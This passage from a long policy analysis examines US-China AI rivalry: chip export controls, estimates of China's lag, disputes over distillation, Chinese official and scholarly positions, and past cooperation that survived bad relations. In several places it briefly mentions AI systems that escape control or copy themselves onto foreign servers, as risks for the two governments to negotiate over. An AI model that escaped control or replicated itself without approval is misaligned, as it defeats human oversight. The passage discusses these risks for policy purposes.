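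The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 does not fit this pattern well. The United States then had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had not given up. McGuire notes that the treaty set the same limits for both countries and that both had already tested many weapons. Both could also keep testing underground. A country that is behind may therefore sign a narrow limit that lets the main competition continue. Amodei's proposed ban on AI help with biological weapons would be roughly this kind of limit.

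The wish to win the rivalry outright predates the current alarm about AI. In April 2024 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the essay *No Substitute for Victory* in *Foreign Affairs*. Its opening, in the Hudson Institute's version, accuses Biden of pursuing a short-term thaw and warns that his diplomacy would "generate only complacency".

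The replies, which ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?* quotes at length, mostly objected that such a policy would be dangerous. Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's National Security Council, wrote that Beijing would have little reason for restraint if it thought Washington wanted total victory. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg expected the policy to leave China's leaders stronger at home and unwilling to cooperate on shared concerns. Pottinger and Gallagher answered in *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. They cited the historian Richard Pipes, who had argued in 1984 that only failure would make the Soviet Union less aggressive.

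Soviet history provides some support for both sides. Gorbachev did make concessions when his country was struggling. But Petrov's false alarm came during a period of heavy American pressure in the early 1980s, as did a NATO exercise six weeks later that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for a real attack. Pressure might make a rival more willing to compromise after several years but more likely to misread a warning in the meantime, and both effects matter to anyone mainly worried about catastrophe.

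### How chip controls are meant to work

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A developer with fewer or slower chips must wait longer or train a smaller model. The United States hopes to delay each new Chinese model by keeping the best chips from Chinese companies. Americans can use the delay to test their own systems, prepare defences or bargain.

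Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a lead could help. In April 2026 the company disclosed that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it gave selected defenders access to the model first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger, but delay is useful if engineers repair the flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them just as easily.

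The controls have grown in stages since October 2022, partly because companies kept finding ways around them. The original rule measured how fast chips exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to a measure of computing performance relative to chip size and extended its licensing rules to more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained. In December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, that package aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI.

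Trump has been less consistent. In May 2025 his administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That December he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If demand stays low, the sales will do little to narrow the gap, but Washington will also gain little from offering more H200s in a negotiation.

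Renting chips abroad had become a much larger gap in the controls. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimated remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The estimate predates the rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November.

Under that rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its newer ones, according to VOA's *US moves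 to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Either number is far too small to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot simply spread one large training run across several buildings. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected data centres to run models it has already trained.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that it covers customers who train models for Chinese companies. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will decide each application on its merits.

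The rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive unchanged. Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company could cite both positions to challenge the rule in court.

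### How far behind is China?

Analysts usually express the gap in months, measured from when an American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed it performed about as well as the best American models. American and British government testers put it closer to six months behind in cyber skills, McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. China Daily's benchmark figure, from Bloomberg Intelligence, measures something different.

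| Estimate of the gap | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (McGuire, spring 2026) | Expert judgement | Others cannot repeat it |
| About 6 months (US and UK governments, July 2026) | Tests of Kimi K3's cyber skills | Covers one model and one kind of skill |
| 6 to 8 months (McGuire, July 2026) | Judgement, partly from those tests | Not independent of the estimate above |
| 6 to 12 months (McGuire, September 2026) | Judgement about leading laboratories | Wide range |
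| About 3 per cent (Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026) | Comparison of benchmark scores | A small difference in scores can hide a large one in use |

These estimates agree fairly well, but three of them come from one analyst. They also leave out much of what companies have not released, and American developers have restricted access to some of their strongest models.

McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. Taken literally, that makes a six-month lead a little less than a threefold advantage and a 12-month lead an eightfold one. "Capability" is too loosely defined for these figures to be exact, but they show why he wants a longer lead. He thinks much tighter controls could extend it from eight months to 18 or 24.

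The main reason to doubt this is that four years of controls have not produced such a lead. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms, yet he says it is not falling further behind. Sebastian Mallaby, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the controls had failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). McGuire blames the loopholes. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and if that is right, the model is poor evidence that China can manage without them. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The November rule should provide a better test, because if the lead has not grown by late 2027, it would be hard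 to blame rented chips.

### The dispute over copied outputs

McGuire also blames distillation, training one model on another's outputs, for keeping the gap small. Distilling a rival's model can take millions of questions. American laboratories distil their own models but forbid competitors to distil them. The three leading American laboratories and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a massive scale, and in July Bessent called it "IP theft".

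Some evidence supports the accusation against Moonshot. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes in a similar way, but a model could also pick up these habits from the many Claude conversations on the public internet. The companies' own records of suspicious accounts would be stronger evidence, though the companies have an interest in the outcome. Calling this "theft" is also debatable, since the copier breaks a service's terms but never gets the model's weights.

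Distillation weakens the case for relying on a lead in models alone. To make money from a model, a company has to let customers use it, and any of them could copy it. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop this entirely. He would instead cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, because distillation replaces only part of the training and they need chips for the rest. Distillation might also pass on a model's skills without all of its safeguards, so a fast American developer could help produce the careless rival it fears.

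The accusations also hurt diplomacy. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thought they were pushing Washington towards a ban on Chinese models while Beijing told its users to remove Anthropic's. He saw the AI Dialogue as a way out. A ban would also hurt American businesses, since Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

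### Does a lead buy caution or speed?

If American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they could in principle spend four of those months on extra testing and still release first. But a company eight months ahead of the Chinese developer Moonshot may be only weeks ahead of an American competitor, so it has little time to spare unless the government makes both American companies wait.

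Officials' findings delayed an OpenAI release in 2026, but the administration has more often tried to protect the American lead by moving fast. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a reasonable argument for strong defensive tools, but it doesn't help decide how long to test a model that might itself escape control. Amodei would keep the chip controls and slow AI development at home, and both governments dislike part of that combination.

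McGuire's plan has a similar tension. He wants the largest possible lead so that Beijing will eventually accept limits, but every month that American developers spend on caution shrinks that lead. He could reply that tighter controls would slow China enough for the United States to be cautious and still keep a large lead. That is possible, but only if someone in Washington decides in advance how much of the lead to give up for safety.

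### Do controls keep Beijing away from talks?

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead think a lead makes talks with China easier. Sullivan wanted the United States to stay several generations ahead in key technologies while keeping room for cooperation (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, The Wire China, 2026). Mark Beall (2026), the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, urged Trump to use American leverage over the inputs China needs. In Townhall, a conservative outlet, he proposed a "competition floor" under which the two countries would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI and compete without restraint on everything else. A government confident of its lead has less to lose by sharing test methods, and its critics at home will find it harder to call the talks a surrender.

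Controls have not stopped the leaders from meeting. When Commerce released the November rule, China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Trump and Xi still met three days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. McGuire predicted in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement accurately, it suggests that McGuire was a little too pessimistic, though it is only a spoken promise so far.

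Beijing gives up very little by meeting, however, and there is little evidence that pressure makes it concede anything. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about Mythos helped revive the talks in 2026, which fits McGuire's view that China will negotiate when American models frighten it. But Mythos also frightened Washington, which had shown little interest in such talks before.

There is better evidence that good relations can weaken the controls. The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Even Doshi, who had defended diplomacy against Pottinger and Gallagher, said in the Council on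 Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that Xi wanted to lock in stable relations and use the time better than the United States. McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda of any safety talks so that Beijing cannot trade one for the other.

McGuire and those who want narrow talks disagree less than they seem to. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticised him for treating a discussion of risks as if it were an arms control negotiation. But VOA reported after the September summit that McGuire also thinks dialogue can help each government understand the dangers and can serve as a confidence-building measure. They differ mainly over what should happen while the talks go on. In his May proposal, McGuire did not specify how far ahead the United States would have to be before Beijing gave up, or before Washington should offer terms. Without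 such a threshold, a president who would rather not negotiate can always say the lead is still too small.

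## How Chinese officials and scholars see it

Chinese officials mostly blame the United States for the lack of progress on shared dangers. They say that China takes AI risks seriously and that Washington undermines cooperation by trying to hold back Chinese technology. Most of these statements come from the Foreign Ministry, which announces policy that others largely decide. The statements are therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what it would concede in private.

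### What Beijing asks for

A good short statement of the official position is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi announced it a year after the first American chip controls, and officials still repeat its main demands:

- Every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system.
- AI should always remain under human control, and developers should build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.
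- Developing countries should have a bigger say in the rules, and governments should discuss a new international institution within the United Nations.
- No country should form "exclusive groups" to obstruct others, or disrupt supply chains through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

The phrase about social systems means that Communist Party rule should not count against China. That conflicts with Amodei's plan for democracies to agree on limits among themselves. The initiative covers catastrophic risk less fully. It addresses misuse by terrorists and organised criminals and calls for major countries to be prudent about military AI, but it contains nothing on engineered viruses or slowing AI development.

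Xi has since been more specific. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre CISS, described the speech in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In Shenzhen that November, Xi again asked for coordination with the United States on AI risks. But the state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), has only one sentence on AI, after trade, drugs, migration and online fraud.

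Translation makes these statements harder to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who warns about AI *anquan* may have in mind a model that escapes its operators, a foreign cyberattack, or posts that threaten public order. When the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on building a system to manage AI security risks, he could have meant all three. "Human control" is also vague, so American and Chinese negotiators could easily agree on the phrase and discover much later that they meant different things by it.

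The argument for wider participation is much the same as the one behind the Toda Peace Institute's proposal. Wider participation also suits China, which can expect more support at the United Nations than in a group of rich democracies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xiao reports that it has now launched in Shanghai. Some people in Washington saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI. Launching the organization at home is somewhat at odds with China's insistence that the United Nations should be the main channel, although Chinese officials could reasonably say that the two complement each other.

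The AI Dialogue made the tension more obvious. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, whether talks between two countries meant that China had moved towards the American model. Guo answered that China still wanted the United Nations in the main role and would also keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that a month later Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said the two countries should discuss rules that could apply worldwide. That could mean the two strongest countries write a draft and invite everyone else to sign. This would be faster than a negotiation among more than 190 governments, but harder to describe as equal.

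Beijing also objects to talking under pressure. In September another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said Washington should honour what the two presidents had agreed and stop making baseless accusations about Chinese AI, the Turkish outlet Sonsöz reported in *Çin'den ABD'ye çağrı*. She did not say that China would refuse to talk otherwise.

### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

Nuclear strategists usually say two countries have strategic stability when neither would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Trump and Xi endorsed at their May 2026 summit is much broader. It "speaks as much to politics and economics as it does to the military balance", Davenport (2026) wrote in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, published in Arms Control Today. Trump said he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization" at the summit, but Wang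 Yi's statement afterwards did not mention nuclear arms control.

Xi himself defined "constructive strategic stability" as stability in which cooperation comes first, competition stays moderate, differences remain manageable and peace lasts, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump meeting charts course for constructive strategic stability in China-U.S. ties*. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington mainly promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

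| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship, May 2026 | Cooperation first, moderate competition, manageable differences, lasting peace | Fairness and reciprocity |
| Basis of the relationship, September 2026 | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Mutual respect, fairness and reciprocity |
| Taiwan, in the May accounts | The most important issue between the two countries | Not mentioned |
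| Main result of the May summit | A new description of the relationship | New boards for trade and investment, along with Chinese purchases |
| Name of the new technology talks | AI dialogue | Super Intelligence dialogue |

The word "respect", added in September, has a fairly definite meaning in Chinese diplomacy. Liu notes that Wang Yi's explanation of stability included respect for China's "core interests" and for the three joint communiqués (1972, 1979 and 1982), which set out how the two countries would handle Taiwan. Xi presented the new wording as adding substance to the relationship, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

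American officials have put less weight on the word "respect". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet published that night, left it out of the title, although the text included it, according to a summary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported. The Trump administration tends to ask for reciprocity in trade, so Bessent may have been thinking only about tariffs. But Chinese officials who consider respect a promise about Taiwan will notice when American officials leave the word out.

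The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The American fact sheet said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence", according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. If their records can differ on something as simple and harmless as a label, the two governments will need written definitions before they rely on an agreement about what counts as an emergency.

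The broad Chinese meaning also matters because Beijing includes the AI talks in it. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo calling the AI Dialogue "integral to" the new relationship. While relations are good, this protects the talks, since a Chinese official who cancelled them would be damaging a project that Xi personally defined. But if a dispute over Taiwan wrecks the relationship, Beijing has a reason to suspend the talks too. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that American handling of Taiwan directly affects strategic stability. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which would be a good place to commit to continuing talks on catastrophic risk during other disputes.

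### What Chinese scholars would discuss

Chinese scholars have been proposing agendas for AI talks since Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 to hold them. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua proposed one in a January 2024 article that CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They expected more agreement on crime, terrorism, privacy and ways of identifying AI-made text and video than on military AI. On military AI, they suggested that each side voluntarily explain its position and that the two discuss how to prevent a crisis. They doubted that the major AI powers would agree on arms control soon, partly because inspectors would struggle to check software.

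That caution was mostly justified but slightly too strong. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without inspectors because neither country was giving up anything it was known to want.

By the time of that statement, the two governments had held one round of official talks, in Geneva, and had not set a date for a second. *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (Sun and Zhang 2024), by two other researchers at CISS, gives three reasons why such talks stall. First, government meetings turn technical questions into political ones. Second, American restrictions on technology then displace the dangers both countries face as the subject of discussion. Third, the two sides arrive with different views of the risks and different hopes for the meeting, so one may count as a failure what the other considers a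 success. The second point roughly matches McGuire's complaint that the Chinese delegation used Geneva to talk about chips, though he blames the delegation and Sun and Zhang blame the restrictions.

Sun and Zhang wanted private experts to meet before each official round to narrow the disagreements, and again afterwards to work on the details. They also suggested that officials discuss particular cases and how each side would respond. This is sensible, because a delegation asked what it would do if a model began copying itself onto foreign servers will find it harder to answer with a general position.

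Xiao's 2026 proposal is more detailed and gives more attention to frontier models. It borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by scientists from many countries:

- Misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. Xiao would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would have the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and consider voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activity.
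- Malfunctions are failures of the AI systems themselves. Here Xiao proposes a regular technical working group on testing before release, reporting incidents, classifying risks and releasing models responsibly.
- Systemic risks are effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Xiao thinks these may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest way for each government to show goodwill.

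As in the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, the easiest topics tend to have the least to do with mass death. A successful meeting about protecting children from chatbots would be little evidence of how either government would handle a runaway model. Xiao's first category is a better test because it is both fairly promising and dangerous.

Xiao, though at a leading Chinese security institute, also criticises Beijing. Xiao writes that the government has repeatedly asked for technical discussion but has not published a clear agenda, which has let Americans set most of the terms. Xiao would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies, reasoning that a modest arrangement could grow into a proper crisis line. Chinese officials, who have tended to be wary of hotlines, may also find this easier to accept.

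A partial agenda appeared after the September summit in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. It listed three:

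1. They would work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
2. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if one side fails to report.
3. They would place AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a bigger voice for other countries.

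The second item is the most surprising, because a penalty for failing to report would go further than anything Bessent has described in public. It would also be awkward for China, whose officials have often been slow to disclose bad news at home. But Yuyuan Tantian carries less authority than the Foreign Ministry, and the Chinese government can use such an account to test ideas it later drops. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the round as due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

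### Is safety a way to hold China back?

Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier on Saturday 12 September, and on Monday a reporter asked Guo about the calls to slow AI down. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development instead. A Global Times editorial went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

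Guo was rejecting a package in which Amodei also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting chips. Guo did not say how China would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally. Bessent may well be right that the Chinese would never pause, but no American government seems to have tested this with an offer.

Even a slowdown that applied equally to both countries would favor the one ahead, since it would tend to preserve the existing gap. A Chinese official who expects China to catch up within a year or two would be accepting second place by agreeing to it. McGuire thinks countries that still hope to win don't accept such limits, and the Global Times editorial seems to make the same argument from the Chinese side. Beijing might accept a slowdown more readily if it covered only the most dangerous work, or if it came with some relief from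 chip restrictions, a trade McGuire wants to prevent.

Chinese opinion varies a good deal. Wang and Zhu wrote in 2024 that the idea of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction, but they still thought the two countries should respond to public concern. Sun and Zhang accepted that advanced AI might become hard to control, but accused Washington of a "comprehensive suppression strategy" that made China less willing to cooperate. Neither pair called AI safety a trick, and they were mainly suspicious of the restrictions surrounding the talks, whereas the Global Times editorial expressed suspicion of the safety proposals too.

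Other Chinese experts have been more worried about the technology itself. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, joined Western scientists in calling for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently discussed human-level AI in public and stressed safety testing. Both run companies that compete with American ones, so, like Amodei, they have commercial reasons to sound responsible. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

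A Chinese strategist can believe that AI might escape human control and also that Americans exaggerate the danger to protect their lead. American officials who hear only the accusation of exaggeration may wrongly conclude that nobody in Beijing believes AI might escape human control.

### What Beijing wants in return

The main American objection is that China makes safety depend on sanctions relief, and Chinese scholars' writing gives this some support. Wang and Zhu's list of subjects for the AI talks included avoiding the "misuse of export control tools", alongside crime and terrorism. Liu sees a similar risk in the new Board of Investment, where Beijing could press Washington to loosen restrictions in exchange for purchases or other concessions. If safety talks worked the same way, China could withhold a warning about a dangerous model until it got better chips, and the United States would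 be making concessions in return for cooperation that also protects China.

Chinese scholars reply that Washington created the link. Sun and Zhang think the United States cannot expect much trust if it asks for cooperation on AI while suppressing Chinese AI. In the Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research group, put Beijing's side as a question: if Washington wants help with the safety of frontier models but denies China the computing power to build them, what would that help look like?

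Much of the useful work needs few chips. Engineers can compare tests for biological misuse or report an escaped AI agent without access to Nvidia's latest chips. Joint research on the largest models would be harder, because Chinese laboratories would struggle to train or run them at scale under the American controls.

Xiao asks Washington not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The request is modest, since it doesn't require lifting existing ones, but it could still limit when Washington can act. With four meetings between the presidents planned for 2026, and separate talks on AI, "immediately before" could cover a large part of the year. Chinese companies would also know when new controls were least likely.

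The United States also links issues when doing so serves its interests. In May Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, which Reuters valued at $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Both governments let their teams discuss AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Discussing AI in trade talks makes it easier for both sides to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, so Americans who dislike linkage have a good reason to ask for a separate meeting on AI.

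Beijing acted more mildly in November than the American objection would suggest. The rule on renting chips came just before the Shenzhen meeting, the timing Xiao had warned against, yet Xi still used the meeting to ask for closer coordination on AI. This suggests that Beijing can protest against a new restriction without walking out of talks, though it does not show that China would share sensitive information under the same pressure.

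## Does risk reduction survive when relations turn bad?

China protested against new chip rules in November 2026 but kept talking, at a time when relations were fairly good. Supporters of engagement need stronger evidence than that, because they claim that two governments can work on a shared danger while they quarrel over everything else. The main threat to that claim is linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on another. In September 2021 Wang Yi told John Kerry, then Biden's climate envoy, that climate cooperation could not stay an oasis for long if everything around it was desert. Six cases since 2015 give some idea of whether he was right.

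### The promise to stop commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The promise did not cover spying on governments and armies. They also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how each side responded to requests for help with cybercrime.

The promise came out of a dispute. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. Shortly before Xi's visit, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions.

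In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure had both contributed. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so a shift to stealthier hacking would also have lowered its count.

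By late 2018 American officials considered the agreement broken. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that November that China had gone well beyond its limits. In December prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with breaking into firms that run other companies' computer systems. Some security researchers had noticed a revival in Chinese hacking in 2017, which suggests that the tariffs of July 2018 didn't cause it. The campaign in the December indictment had begun by about 2014 and continued through the years when hacking had supposedly declined. Some of the work may have moved from soldiers to more careful spies. The first Trump administration held one of the ministers' meetings, under a new name, in October 2017 and never held another.

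At best, then, the promise helped to keep commercial hacking down for about two years, after American pressure had already started to reduce it.

### The shrinking health office in Beijing

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built up an office in Beijing that helped train Chinese disease investigators. This contact helped in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's gene sequences within weeks and sent samples to the CDC in April. But in August 2018, *The New York Times* reported that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year.

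Meanwhile, the United States was withdrawing its own staff from China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017. One of those who left, an American epidemiologist working inside China's disease control agency, went home in July 2019, about five months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia.

The CDC denied that the loss of her post had delayed the news, and it could be right. Local officials in Wuhan were withholding information from Beijing too, so an American in the capital might have heard little. The heads of the two countries' disease agencies spoke by telephone in early January 2020. But a caller learns only what the other person knows and is free to say, and a colleague working in the same building can sometimes learn more. China did not admit a separate American team, although two Americans joined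 a World Health Organization mission in February.

Neither government announced that it was suspending this cooperation. Bad relations may not have caused the staff cuts, since the CDC said it made them because the Chinese programme had matured. Gradual losses like these are harder to notice and to reverse than a walkout, because there is no cancelled meeting to reschedule.

Influenza cooperation through the World Health Organization held up better. During the tariff war and the pandemic, American and Chinese laboratories kept contributing to its meetings on which strains to use in flu vaccines. The United States left the organization in January 2026, which puts this cooperation in some doubt.

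### What China cut over Taiwan in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks, including the maritime ones under the MMCA. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal help in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

Beijing seems to have cut the contacts it thought Americans would miss most and kept those it valued itself. More than 70,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses that involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, and Washington badly wanted China to stop the trade in the chemicals used to make it. Washington also tended to want military talks more than Beijing did. Beijing did not cut off talks on trade and finance, and in January 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met her Chinese counterpart, Liu He,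 in Zurich.

Most of the contacts eventually resumed. Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks in Bali in November 2022, about three months after the break. Cooperation on drugs and most military contact did not resume until their Woodside meeting a year later, partly because the surveillance balloon had disrupted an earlier attempt to repair relations. In each case the two presidents reopened the channel themselves. Officials who worked on climate or fentanyl do not seem to have been able to reopen one by pointing out how serious the danger was.

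### Maritime talks that stop and start

Talks under the MMCA show the same pattern over a longer period. China froze military contacts in 2010 over an American arms sale to Taiwan, and the maritime talks restarted that October. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not join a scheduled video meeting after a disagreement about the agenda. The two sides met in December 2021, then did not meet again for 28 months, until April 2024 in Honolulu.

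The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China cancelled the maritime talks nearly a year into that period, so their end cannot explain all of the interceptions. American commanders reported fewer dangerous interceptions soon after the Woodside summit, before the talks had restarted. Pilots were probably responding more to orders from above than to anything discussed in the talks. If so, the talks are useful for working out details but depend on leaders who want fewer incidents.

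Military talks have held up much better during economic disputes. An MMCA working group met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, just as Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It met there again from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The United States had restricted China's access to rented chips two days before that meeting. Two weeks before it, defence officials had held talks in Washington on crisis communications. In September the general in charge of Chinese forces around Taiwan had met the American commander for the region, ending a two-year freeze at that level.

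Even now, the military contacts have produced little that is binding. Since Xi's September visit, the two armed forces have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times described progress as slow because American officials disagree among themselves. Such work can stall even if Beijing doesn't suspend it.

### Two sets of talks that met once

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, for the first time in years. The Americans wanted China to explain its growing arsenal and to consider measures such as notice of missile launches. On 17 July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. China had little to lose by suspending them, because the side with fewer warheads has more reason to keep its numbers vague. In 2023 China had roughly 500 warheads, while the United States had about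 3,700 in its stockpile.

Some restraint on nuclear matters survived the suspension. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. In November, only four months after the talks stopped, Biden and Xi made their joint statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Both steps required little sacrifice, and neither required China to reveal how many weapons it was building.

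The AI talks that began in Geneva ended without either government suspending them. The first round went ahead on 14 May 2024, even though Biden announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars that day. In August Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan agreed to arrange a second round and a video call between theatre commanders, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the second round of AI talks had not happened when Biden left office the following January.

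Hostility doesn't explain that difference well, because the same two officials made both promises on the same visit. The commanders had a known purpose and a telephone line. The AI delegations had left Geneva without agreeing on what the talks were about, and the American side had only a few months before an election.

### What the six cases have in common

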